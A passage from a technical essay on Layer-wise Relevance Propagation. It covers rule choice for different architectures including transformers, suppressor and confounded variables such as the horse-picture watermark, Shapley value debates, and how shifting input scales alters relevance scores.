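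In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) varied the settings on three image networks and averaged the results over 1,000 images. Faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and what the model computes, fell when γ was too low or β too high. A high β does harm because it lets the absolute amount of relevance grow from layer to layer. Under α2β1, a neuron with a relevance of 1 can pass on 2 and −1, so the absolute amount may triple in each layer. Over ten layers, it can grow by a factor of 59,049 while the signed total stays at 1.

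There is little systematic evidence on which LRP settings work well. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2023) describes the search for good settings as barely researched and often neglected. It also deals with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales and shifts each neuron's sum. LRP has no standard rule for this layer, so canonization merges it into the weights and bias of the neighbouring linear layer without changing the network's function.

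Merging batch normalisation into the preceding layer can change the relevances. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a sum of 2, and batch normalisation multiplies the sum by −1 and adds 3, for a result of 1. If batch normalisation stays a separate layer under α1β0, the sum makes a negative contribution of −2, so neither input receives any relevance. After merging, the contributions are −3, 1 and a bias of 3, and the second input receives a quarter of the relevance.

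Max-pooling can make relevance change suddenly, whichever of these rules is used. It passes on only the largest of several values, and that value receives all the relevance. If two inputs are almost equal, a tiny change can move all the relevance from one to the other, as Gibaru and Nyiri show for a network that outputs the larger of two numbers.

### Gates, graphs and vectors

The rules so far apply to sums, but many architectures also multiply activations. A recurrent network such as an LSTM (long short-term memory) reads a sequence step by step and multiplies its signals by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of a signal gets through. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4, the product is 2. Input times gradient gives 2 to the gate and 2 to the signal, for a total of 4, which is twice the amount available.

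The usual solution is to assign all the relevance to the signal and treat the gate as a fixed weight. This restores conservation, but an input that acts only through the gate receives no relevance. For example, a network might learn to ignore a thermometer whenever a quality flag marks its reading as faulty. The flag would have zero relevance even though it determines whether the reading is used, so a low score in a gated network is weak evidence that a variable doesn't matter.

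Graph networks have a similar limitation. They represent a molecule, for example, as nodes joined by edges, and update each node in rounds from a weighted sum over its neighbours. If the user holds the edges fixed, each round is an ordinary layer and the standard rules apply, but the edges get no relevance. To find which groups of atoms act together, a user can keep the relevance of each route through the graph separate instead of adding it up at the nodes. The computation grows quickly, since with four neighbours per node, three rounds produce 64 routes into every node.

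In an equivariant network, internal features include vectors that rotate with the input. This keeps the predicted energy of a molecule independent of its orientation, but the components of each vector change as the molecule turns. Suppose the output is the squared length of the vector (3, 4), which is 25. Splitting each product equally between its two factors gives the components relevances of 9 and 16. If the molecule turns until the vector points along the first axis, the relevances become 25 and 0, although the output is still 25. These components belong to the first of the three cases, variables with no physical meaning by themselves, so the user should add their relevances before interpreting them.

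### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, combine several of these problems. An attention layer computes a score for every pair of tokens (words or parts of words), and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights $A$. For each token, the output is a weighted sum of all the tokens' value vectors, which gives $O = AV$ in matrix form. Both $A$ and $V$ depend on the input, so $AV$ is a product of activations.

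An earlier method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends relevance only through the values, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* explains. This is the gate solution again, and it has the same cost: a token that matters only because it directs attention elsewhere gets no relevance. AttnLRP (2024) splits each product equally between its two factors instead. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, give its rule for the attention weights as

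$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p A_{ji}V_{ip}\,\frac{R(O_{jp})}{2\,O_{jp}+\varepsilon},$$

and the 2 in the denominator leaves the other half for the values. The rule improved scores in tests that insert or delete tokens.

Under equal splitting, however, the shares depend on how the programmer grouped the multiplication. Let q = 2, k = 3 and v = 4, so that the product is 24. Computing it as (q·k)·v gives half of the relevance to v and a quarter each to q and k, so q, k and v receive 6, 6 and 12. Computing it as q·(k·v) gives them 12, 6 and 6. Linear attention has no softmax, so it can be computed in either order. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* describes this kind of failure as general to LRP, which violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function should have the same explanation.

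For the softmax, with scores $x_i$ and attention weights $s_i$, AttnLRP uses

$$R(x_i) = x_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i\sum_j R(s_j)\Big).$$

Scores of 1 and 0 produce attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the scores receive relevances of 0.27 and 0. Scores of 11 and 10 produce the same attention weights but receive relevances of 2.96 and −2.69. The total is still 0.27, but the individual shares depend on an offset that doesn't affect the network's output. The photon angle problem therefore also occurs inside the network, where only the difference between the scores has a meaning.

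Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling every activation therefore leaves its output unchanged (apart from the effect of a small stabilising constant), so the products of inputs and gradients sum to zero and the total relevance is lost. The common remedy is to treat the standard deviation as a constant, which makes the layer linear. This makes the explanation somewhat less accurate, because it leaves out any effect an input has on the standard deviation.

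#### Positional encodings

Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so transformers add a positional encoding, which is a set of numbers that marks each token's place in the sequence. In a transformer that reads hourly measurements, the encoding for the seventh hour contains no measurement. The network may still depend on it for good reason, because order can change what a sequence means, as it does with the words in a sentence.

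*Revisiting LRP* (NeurIPS 2025) found that existing LRP methods for transformers ignored positional encodings, which broke conservation and lost the relevance that belongs to position and structure. To fix this, it treats each input as a token paired with a position and adds rules for the main kinds of encoding. These include rotary encodings, which rotate the internal vectors by an angle that depends on position.

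When the network adds a token's contribution to its position's, dividing the pair's relevance between them is less meaningful. Suppose a token contributes 3, its position contributes 1, and their sum has a relevance of 2. Dividing the relevance in proportion to the contributions gives shares of 1.5 and 0.5. Adding 1 to the contribution of every token and subtracting 1 from that of every position leaves the network's function unchanged, but the shares become 2 and 0. The relevance of the pair is 2 in both versions, so that is the number to report. A high score for a position alone does not establish that the network relies on order, and shuffling the sequence is a better test.

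### Attempts to reduce hand-tuning

Published values of γ vary widely, which leaves much for users to decide. Julia-XAI's default is 0.25. Lee and Millan Arias set γ to 1 for sentiment analysis and 0.001 for question answering, and Binder and colleagues used 100 and 1,000 for images. The definitions also differ slightly, since some boost positive weights and others boost positive contributions. The two are equivalent where activations cannot be negative, but most transformers have activations that can be.

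Binder and colleagues explain why a small γ can make relevances very large. A ReLU would output zero for a neuron with contributions of 1 and −3, but newer activation functions let some negative values through, so the neuron may carry relevance. Boosting the positive contribution makes the denominator (1 + γ) − 3, which is zero at γ = 2. At γ = 1.9, the inputs receive −29 and 30 times the neuron's relevance, and at γ = 100, they receive 1.03 and −0.03 times. To bound the relevances, Binder and colleagues require γ to exceed both 1 and the square of the ratio of negative to positive contributions, here 3² = 9, at every neuron with some positive contribution. They did not check whether their own experiments in the 2025 version met this condition.

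Binder and colleagues presented the work at the CVPR computer vision conference in June 2026, along with an automatically tuned version called lifted γ. To test how fast averaged heatmaps stabilize, they made two sets of noisy copies of each of 1,000 images, averaged the heatmaps within each set, and measured the distance between the two averages. The table gives this distance for the squared gradient divided by the distance for LRP, using 25 copies, γ = 1,000 and heatmaps scaled to equal size. A ratio above 1 means that LRP stabilized faster.

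| Network | Fixed γ | Lifted γ |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny (a transformer) | 0.2 | 2.1 |

Without the scaling, the ratio for EfficientNet rises from 0.9 to 1,296.8, but much of the increase comes from the different sizes of the numbers in the two kinds of heatmap. The 2025 version reported 2,217.5 for the same unscaled comparison with fixed γ, so tuning may not account for the whole difference. With 100 copies instead of 25, the scaled ratio for lifted γ falls to 1.0 on EfficientNet but rises slightly on the other two networks. A heatmap can also be wrong even if it settles quickly. The user still has to supply a starting value, which made a difference on EfficientNet but almost none on ResNet.

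*EVO-LRP* (2025) tunes the settings with an evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the ones that score best on faithfulness, sparseness and sensitivity. The user then has to choose the scores instead of γ, and *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* warns that the available metrics partly contradict each other. Sparseness is a risky target when the question is whether a variable without physical meaning matters, because it favors explanations that concentrate relevance on a few inputs even if the network uses many.

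Most LRP software needs a rule for every type of layer, so each new architecture requires new code. DynamicLRP, which Lee and Millan Arias introduced in December 2025, instead has rules for 47 elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. It applies them to the record of operations that deep-learning software keeps for computing gradients. This record often lacks values that LRP needs. For instance, the gradient of a sum doesn't depend on its terms, so the software doesn't store them. DynamicLRP postpones dividing the relevance at that point, continues down the network until it can reconstruct the missing values, then completes the calculation. It handled all but one of 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and audio.

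Lee and Millan Arias measured faithfulness by removing inputs in order of relevance, and higher scores are better:

| Model and data | Existing LRP software | DynamicLRP |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, images | 1.69 | 1.77 |
| ViT-b-16 (a transformer), images | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, film reviews | 3.73 | 3.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Wikipedia text | 3.16 | 2.59 |

The general method performed as well as or better than specialised software on images, but worse on the language model. Lee and Millan Arias attribute the worse result to the method spreading relevance more widely over tokens of similar influence, which a ranking-based test penalises. In question answering with the language model BERT, the general method's top-scoring token lay within the model's predicted answer in 98.6% of cases, compared with 80.5% for the existing software.

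Besides γ, the user has to check the rules for individual operations. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest splitting relevance by the absolute size of the terms. Bach and colleagues use the same split in a counterexample, where a variable that lowers the output can appear to raise it.

In November 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri gave the whole family of rules a common mathematical basis by treating relevance as a flow through the network, in which every hidden neuron must pass on exactly what it receives. The user supplies a template for how each neuron should divide its relevance, and the solution is the unique flow with zero relative entropy (a measure of the mismatch between two distributions) to that template. Using the signed contributions as the template gives LRP-0, and using only the positive contributions gives α1β0.

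This also repairs LRP-αβ at neurons whose contributions all have the same sign. In the worked network, α2β1 gave the inputs relevances of 6 and 0. Under the repaired rule, h₂ passes on only its relevance of 2, and the inputs get 5 and −1. Another variant sets α separately for each neuron, based on how active it is compared with the most active neuron in its layer. This variant had the highest faithfulness of the rules tested on the image network ConvNeXt-Tiny.

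The flow view also makes a new rule possible, Sinkhorn relevance propagation, which fits all the layers jointly. Suppose an input feeds two hidden neurons equally, and these contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5. Ordinary LRP sends 4 through the first neuron because it follows only the last layer, while the Sinkhorn rule sends 3.33 as a compromise between the layers. But the Sinkhorn result changes when a hidden neuron's activation is doubled and its outgoing weights are halved, even though the network still computes the same function. In the flow view, choosing a rule means choosing a template. Gibaru and Nyiri state that their theorem does not determine which template to use or guarantee faithfulness, so the user still has to justify the choice.

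| Network type | Usual rules | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, with ReLU | LRP-0 or LRP-ε near the output, LRP-γ below; z-B for bounded inputs, w-squared for unbounded ones | Relevance measured from a zero that nobody chose, especially in regression |
| Convolutional | Merged batch normalisation; LRP-ε near the output, LRP-γ or α1β0 below | The same heatmap for different classes under α1β0; sudden changes at max-pooling |
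| Recurrent, with gates | LRP-ε for sums; all relevance of a product to the signal | No relevance for inputs that act only through a gate |
| Graph | Standard rules with fixed edges, or relevance for each route | No relevance for the edges; too many routes to read |
| Equivariant | Equal splitting of products, then a sum over vector components | Shares of single components that change with the axes |
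| Transformer | AttnLRP or relevance through values only; constant standard deviation in normalisation; token and position as a pair | Shares that depend on arbitrary offsets or on the order of multiplication; lost positional relevance |

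## When the data put relevance on an unrelated variable

Even with a well-chosen rule, LRP can give a high score to a variable that a scientist would call irrelevant, because the network depends on it. A confounder may have linked the variable to the target in the training data, or the variable may be a suppressor, which helps the network remove noise from another input. Relevance scores look the same in both cases, but a network that relies on a confounded variable may fail on new data, while a suppressor usually improves predictions.

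### The watermark in the horse pictures

The best-known confounder that LRP has helped uncover is a watermark. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. A Fisher vector classifier is an older type of model that applies a linear classifier to statistics of small image patches, and LRP has rules for such models too. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses, with an average precision of 81.6 out of 100 for the network and 80.5 for the Fisher vector classifier. In the heatmaps, the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was concentrated on a copyright watermark in the bottom left corner.

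When Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the watermark, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the watermark into a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". They also found similar watermarks in about a fifth of the dataset's horse pictures. Presumably someone who specialised in horses had marked their own photographs. If so, the confounder is the source of the picture, which influences both whether it contains a horse and whether it has a watermark. The test pictures came from the same collection, so relying on the watermark improved the test score and nobody had noticed the problem.

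The neural network had a similar fault. It accepts only square images, so the software padded the borders of other images by repeating their edge pixels. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network learned to use it as evidence for an aeroplane. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected heatmaps by eye, and found it only when they clustered the heatmaps of the whole dataset. Padding has no physical meaning by itself, but here it was also associated with the target. A later review, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, lists medical imaging models that relied on hospital identifiers and scanner properties.

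The heatmap alone would have been weak evidence against the Fisher vector classifier. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of a dataset with 4,800 pictures of each. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In the balanced version, half of each did, and the third version had no watermarks. The watermark predicted the label only in the confounded data, and the networks trained on that data evidently used it as a sign of a dog. The probability that they would score a random dog picture above a random cat picture fell from 0.92 on confounded test data to 0.79 on balanced data.

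Clark and colleagues then measured how much relevance fell on the watermarked area, using five attribution methods, including two versions of LRP with the settings from the 2019 study. The watermark stood out in all cases, even for networks trained without watermarked pictures. The watermark's presence in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the measure, while its role in the training data explained at most 3%. The heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter.

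Because Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of each score, this measure can't show whether the watermark counted in favour of "dog" in one network and against it in another. Still, their result means that a bright watermark in a heatmap doesn't prove the network learned to rely on it. The conclusion about the horse pictures is safer because it also rests on the edited pictures and the search through the dataset.

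### How an unrelated variable improves a prediction

The outdoor temperature has nothing to do with whether a collision produced a Higgs boson. But if it shifts the detector's energy readings, a network that receives both the reading and the temperature can subtract the shift and improve its predictions, which makes the temperature a suppressor.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, start from the simplest possible case, which *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) also uses. The first input is a signal $s$ plus noise $d$, and the second input is the noise alone:

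$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The target is the signal $s$, so the best model is $f = x_1 - x_2$, which recovers it exactly. With a signal of 1 and noise of 3, the inputs are $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 3$, and the output is 1. LRP-0 multiplies each input by its weight, so it assigns 4 to $x_1$ and −3 to the unrelated variable $x_2$, which is three times the size of the output.

Its sign depends on the noise, as we can see by keeping the signal at 1 and changing $d$:

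| Noise | x₁ | x₂ | Output | LRP-0 (x₁, x₂) | α1β0 (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4, −3 | 1, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 | −2, 3 | 0, 1 |

Under α1β0, the rule that propagates relevance only through positive contributions, x₂ gets no relevance when the noise is 3 and all of it when the noise is −3. The w-squared rule would give each input 0.5 every time. So changing the rule doesn't reliably remove the relevance from x₂.

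To see how much x₂ helps, suppose the signal is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. Guessing the signal from the sign of x₁ is right 63% of the time. Guessing from x₂ alone is right 50% of the time, no better than chance. With both inputs, the model is always right.

Although x₂ has no information about the target on its own, it can help a lot once x₁ is known. If x₁ is 4, the signal and noise could be 1 and 3 or −1 and 5. An x₂ of 3 means that the noise is 3 and the signal is 1. Since removing x₂ makes the predictions worse, it also counts as important in tests such as pixel flipping.

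### The Gaussian version

In practice, the second input rarely measures exactly the same noise as the first. Wilming and colleagues therefore analyse a more general model:

$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2.$$

Here $z$ is the class, either 1 or −1 with equal probability. The noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are normally distributed around zero, with variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ and correlation $c$. The classifier with the fewest errors uses the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where

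$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}.$$

The factor α only scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1. The term $c\,(s_1/s_2)\,x_2$ is the best estimate of the noise in x₁ based on x₂. The classifier subtracts this estimate from x₁ and classifies by the sign of the remainder. If the two noise terms are uncorrelated, $c$ is zero and so is the weight of x₂.

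For variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71, so the unrelated variable's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative one's. Including the unrelated variable raises the accuracy from 87% to 97%. For variances of 1 and 0.15 and a correlation of −0.8, the weights are about 0.44 and 0.90, so the unrelated variable has about twice the weight of the informative one.

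These comparisons of weights overstate the problem for LRP. A weight depends on the units of its input: measuring x₂ in kilometres instead of metres would make its values 1,000 times smaller and its weight 1,000 times larger. LRP-0 multiplies the weight by the input, so the units cancel out. The typical (root-mean-square) relevance of x₂, as a fraction of that of x₁, is

$$\frac{|c|\,s_1}{\sqrt{1 + s_1^2}},$$

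which is 53% in the first example and 57% in the second. The fraction can't reach 100% in this model, although x₂ can still outscore x₁ for individual inputs, such as those where x₁ happens to be close to zero. The suppressor's relevance is therefore smaller than its weight suggests, but far from negligible.

The theory behind LRP allows the suppressor a score of zero. In the simple example with noise of 3, the point (3, 3) is a valid root of $x_1 - x_2$, and measuring from it gives relevances of 1 and 0. Wilming and colleagues note that using the noise as the root point removes the suppressor's relevance in linear models. This requires first estimating the noise from the data, which is the idea behind pattern-based corrections.

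### The statistical association property

Many users would take a high score for x₂ to mean that it has something to do with the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a variable should count as important only if this is true. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call the corresponding requirement on a method the statistical association property. A method has the property if a significant nonzero score for variable $x_j$ always means that $x_j$ and the target $y$ are statistically dependent:

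$$x_j \text{ receives importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y.$$

LRP lacks this property, as do gradients, the common forms of Shapley value and several other popular methods. In a linear model, LRP-0 scores each variable by its weight times its input value, although Haufe and colleagues state that LRP scores reduce to the weights alone. Their conclusion still holds, because a suppressor with a nonzero weight gets a nonzero score for almost every input.

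Their example of a suppressor is age. Suppose that a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and that normal blood pressure depends on age. A good model compares each patient's blood pressure with what is normal for that age. As an invented example, let normal pressure be 100 plus half the patient's age, and let the model output the excess over this. A 60-year-old with a pressure of 150 and a 20-year-old with a pressure of 130 both have an excess of 20. LRP-0 assigns −30 to age for the older patient and −10 for the younger one. A doctor who read these scores as medical facts would conclude that old age protects against the disease.

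Haufe and colleagues argue that methods without the property can't reliably serve their main purposes. One purpose is diagnosing faults in a model or its data. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might reject a good model because age scores highly. A hiring model may put weight on an applicant's sex to remove the influence of sex from another variable, so a high score for sex doesn't establish that the model discriminates. The scores also can't identify confounders, because they don't show which variables are associated with the target.

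The same problem arises in scientific discovery, where a researcher looking for causes of the disease would waste time studying age. The scores are also a poor guide to interventions. Changing a suppressor in the model's input may change the prediction, but it does not affect the target. Advice based on such scores might get an applicant approved by a bank's loan model without making them any more likely to repay.

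The counterexamples are simple and the mathematics is sound, but the property is only a necessary condition, so some misleading scores satisfy it. Relevance assigned to the horse watermark does, because watermarks and horses were associated in the data. The property also doesn't determine how to score a suppressor that contains even a trace of the signal. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that the correct score is unclear in this case.

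Interactions cause a more serious difficulty, because the property is defined for one variable at a time. Suppose a disease occurs when a patient has exactly one of two gene variants, and each variant is present in half the population, independently of the other. Neither variant on its own is associated with the disease, but together they determine it. A method with the property would have to give both a score of zero, so it would miss the kind of genetic interaction that Haufe and colleagues mention as a hoped-for discovery. Wilming and colleagues leave defining importance for interacting variables to future work.

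### The case for explaining the model

The opposing view is that an explanation should describe what the model computes, and the model does compute with x₂. If the sensor for x₂ fails and reads zero, the output in the first example jumps from 1 to 4. An engineer needs to know about that dependence, and a score of zero for x₂ would hide it. The association between a variable and the target can also differ between populations, so a score that depended on it could change even though the network and its input stayed the same.

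Researchers have mostly argued about this in connection with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an input over all the orders in which inputs can be added. Calculating them requires deciding what the model outputs when only some inputs are known. The interventional version fills in the missing inputs with values drawn independently of the known ones, while the conditional version uses values that are likely given the known ones.

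The two versions give different values in the suppressor example, where x₁ = 4, x₂ = 3, the signal is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. Under the interventional version, adding x₂ always lowers the output by 3, so x₁ gets 4 and x₂ gets −3, the same as under LRP-0. Under the conditional version, knowing x₂ alone leaves the expected output at 0, knowing x₁ alone raises it to 0.42, and knowing both raises it to 1. Averaging each variable's contribution over both orders gives x₁ a value of 0.71 and x₂ a value of 0.29.

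| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4 | −3 |
| Interventional Shapley value | 4 | −3 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Deep Taylor with the root point at the noise | 1 | 0 |

A method that takes account of the data can still lack the statistical association property. The conditional version assigns relevance to x₂ because x₂ adds information once x₁ is known.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, favour the interventional version for almost all purposes. Sarpong and Commey summarise their argument as being that the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland favoured the conditional version for risk management. They objected that the interventional version tests the model on inputs that never occur, which can produce implausibly large values when inputs are highly correlated.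 In our example, it combines x₁ = 4 with x₂ = 0, which would require a signal of 4 when the only possible signals are 1 and −1. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) tries to unify the two versions by splitting the value into parts.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between the conditional and interventional versions depends on the question. They trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but the conditional version still gave it importance because it is correlated with the inputs. The interventional version gave it zero. They consider the conditional result useful because it can reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive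 attribute that its designers left out.

Chen and colleagues use a loan application as their example of a question about the model. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, and the answer depends on how the bank's own model will respond. The researchers trained a model on data from the lender LendingClub, ranked each applicant's variables by Shapley value, and replaced the top ones with average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was expected because, in a linear model, that ranking starts with the variable whose replacement changes the output most.

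The other example is a question about nature. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional version recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread the credit over each group. But the interventional version also improved when they replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated variables. The interventional calculation took seconds, while the conditional one took six hours. The experiment doesn't settle the argument about suppressors, because the only noise in the simulated response was random, so no gene could help to remove it.

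Chen and colleagues conclude that being true to the model is best for most applications, because the aim is usually to explain the model. LRP is true to the model in this sense, at least in the linear case, because it doesn't use the distribution of the inputs or the correct answers.

### What it means to use a variable

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "the model uses this variable", which can mean several things. They have different answers for the suppressor in the simple example and for the horse watermark:

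| Question | Suppressor x₂ | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output change if this input alone changes? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the output vary with this input across the data? | No | Yes |
| Is this input, taken alone, associated with the target? | No | Yes |
| Does it add information once the other inputs are known? | Yes | Probably |
| Would changing it in the world change the target? | No | No |

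The first two questions have different answers. If the noise in the world rises from 3 to 5, the inputs become 6 and 5 and the output is still 1. But if someone changes x₂ to 5 and leaves x₁ at 4, the output becomes −1. The model depends on x₂ so that its output doesn't vary with the noise.

A nonzero LRP score is at best evidence about the first question. Haufe and colleagues show that such a score alone doesn't support answering yes to the third or fifth. Advocates of explaining the model show that a method should follow the model's function when the first question is what matters. These claims are compatible.

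Diagnosis is still disputed. I think Haufe and colleagues are right that relevance scores alone are not enough for it, but too pessimistic about using them as a starting point. In the horse pictures, LRP highlighted the watermark, and removing and inserting it then confirmed that the classifier depended on it. A suppressor could have passed the same tests, since overwriting x₂ with 5 also reverses the prediction. The evidence for confounding came from the dataset, where the watermark appeared distinctively on pictures of horses. Checking the dataset in this way requires data with known answers, and explanations of the model can't replace it.

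A suppressor helps only while its relationship to the noise stays the same. Suppose x₂ comes from a sensor beside the main instrument, and someone moves the sensor to a place where the noise is equally strong but unrelated. The model $x_1 - x_2$ then adds a second source of noise instead of removing the first, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 59%, below the 63% from x₁ alone. A physicist who finds high relevance on a suppressor should therefore check that its relationship to the noise will hold wherever the model is used.

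### Correlated variables in linear regression

Physical datasets often contain dozens of overlapping variables, and their weights can be hard to interpret even if every variable is related to the target. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, using the simplest kind of model, a weighted sum of the inputs.

One dataset describes 21,263 superconducting materials with 81 variables, and the target is the temperature below which a material loses its electrical resistance. The variables include several kinds of average for each property of the constituent elements, such as the mean and geometric mean of atomic mass. The other dataset describes 40,000 particles in a simulated glass-forming liquid with 60 variables, which are six physical quantities averaged over each of ten distances. The target is how far a particle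 will move.

Sharma and colleagues fitted each model to 500 random samples of the data. When a sample had ten times as many data points as variables, the weights varied so much between samples that the spread was often as large as the average weight. With 200 times as many, the weights became stable and the models predicted well, explaining about 74% of the variation in both training and test data. But the weights still made no physical sense. The mean and geometric mean of the atomic mass carry nearly the same information and correlate with the target in the same direction, yet their weights had opposite signs. In the glass data, the signs of the weights oscillated as the averaging distance increased.

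A model with two variables shows why. Let both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of $r$ between them and correlations of $R_1$ and $R_2$ with the target. The weights that minimise the squared error are

$$w_1 = \frac{R_1 - rR_2}{1 - r^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{R_2 - rR_1}{1 - r^2}.$$

If $r$ is 0.95, $R_1$ is 0.6 and $R_2$ is 0.5, the weights are 1.28 and −0.72. The second variable has a negative weight even though it tends to rise with the target. The two variables carry mostly the same information, and the model uses the small difference between them to refine its prediction. This is similar to suppression, where one variable corrects another.

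The same similarity makes the weights unstable in small samples. Adding 1 to the first weight and subtracting 1 from the second changes the prediction only by the difference between the variables, which is small. Many sets of weights therefore predict almost equally well. Sharma and colleagues measure this with the variance inflation factor, $1/(1 - R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of a variable's variation that the other variables can predict. Values above 10 usually count as severe. One average of the atomic radius had a factor of about 10,000, meaning the other variables predicted 99.99% of its variation, yet it had one of the largest weights in the model.

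A common remedy is ridge regression, which penalises large weights. It made the weights in both datasets more stable and reduced the oscillations, but the weights depend on the strength of the penalty. In the two-variable example, a penalty of 0.1 gives weights of 0.60 and −0.07, while a penalty of 0.2 gives 0.46 and 0.06. The second weight changes sign, but the share of variation explained falls only from 37% to 34%. Sharma and colleagues conclude that a user can't tell from good predictions which penalty produces physically meaningful weights.

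They did not study LRP, but for a linear model, LRP-0 multiplies these weights by the inputs. If both variables in the unpenalised example have a value of 2, their relevances are 2.56 and −1.44. The scores correctly describe the calculation and add up to the output of about 1.13. But a physicist who read the −1.44 as evidence that the second quantity lowers the target would be wrong about the direction of the association.

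## When the method puts relevance on a meaningless variable

A suppressor scores high because the network uses it. A variable can also score high because of the propagation rule or the way the inputs were coded before training. A different rule or coding can then move the relevance to other variables without changing any prediction.

### The zero of the measuring scale

Take a model that outputs 0.1 times the temperature in degrees Celsius. At 26.85 °C the output is 2.685, and LRP-0 assigns all of it to temperature. In kelvins the same temperature is 300, and the same function needs a bias:

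$$f = 0.1\,T_{\text{C}} = 0.1\,T_{\text{K}} - 27.315.$$

The output is still 2.685, but temperature now receives 30 and the bias −27.315. LRP-0 measures each input from zero, and the two scales have their zeros in different places. To see how this affects a comparison between variables, add 0.02 times the relative humidity to the model. At a humidity of 50% this contributes 1:

| Temperature scale | Temperature | Humidity | Bias | Output |
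|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 2.685 | 1 | 0 | 3.685 |
| Fahrenheit | 4.463 | 1 | −1.778 | 3.685 |
| Kelvin | 30 | 1 | −27.315 | 3.685 |
| Kelvin, with the bias left out of the rule | 3.566 | 0.119 | none | 3.685 |

Temperature has 2.7 times the relevance of humidity when temperature is in Celsius and 30 times when it is in kelvins. In the last row, the rule has to divide the whole output between the two inputs, so humidity loses 88% of its relevance because the unit of temperature changed.

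Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated the effect on networks that recognise handwritten digits. The first network took pixel values from 0 to 1. For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first-layer biases to compensate, so both networks had the same weights, outputs and gradients. Their gradient heatmaps were identical, but LRP produced different heatmaps for the two networks.

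For LRP-0 the change is easy to calculate, because in a ReLU network this rule multiplies each input $x_i$ by its gradient $g_i$. Shifting the input by $m_i$ changes its relevance from $x_i g_i$ to $(x_i + m_i)g_i$. Anyone who wants the input to have relevance $s_i$ can therefore choose

$$m_i = \frac{s_i}{g_i} - x_i.$$

In the worked network, x₂ has a value of 1, a gradient of −1 and a relevance of −1. Shifting x₂ by −8 changes its value to −7 and its relevance to 7, which is more than the 5 that x₁ receives. The biases receive −8, and the output is still 4.

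Kindermans and colleagues used this formula to make a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. The shift they applied to the input was small enough to leave the digit visible. The cat appeared with LRP, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a chosen reference. It did not appear with PatternAttribution, which estimates its reference from the data, so the reference shifts with the inputs.

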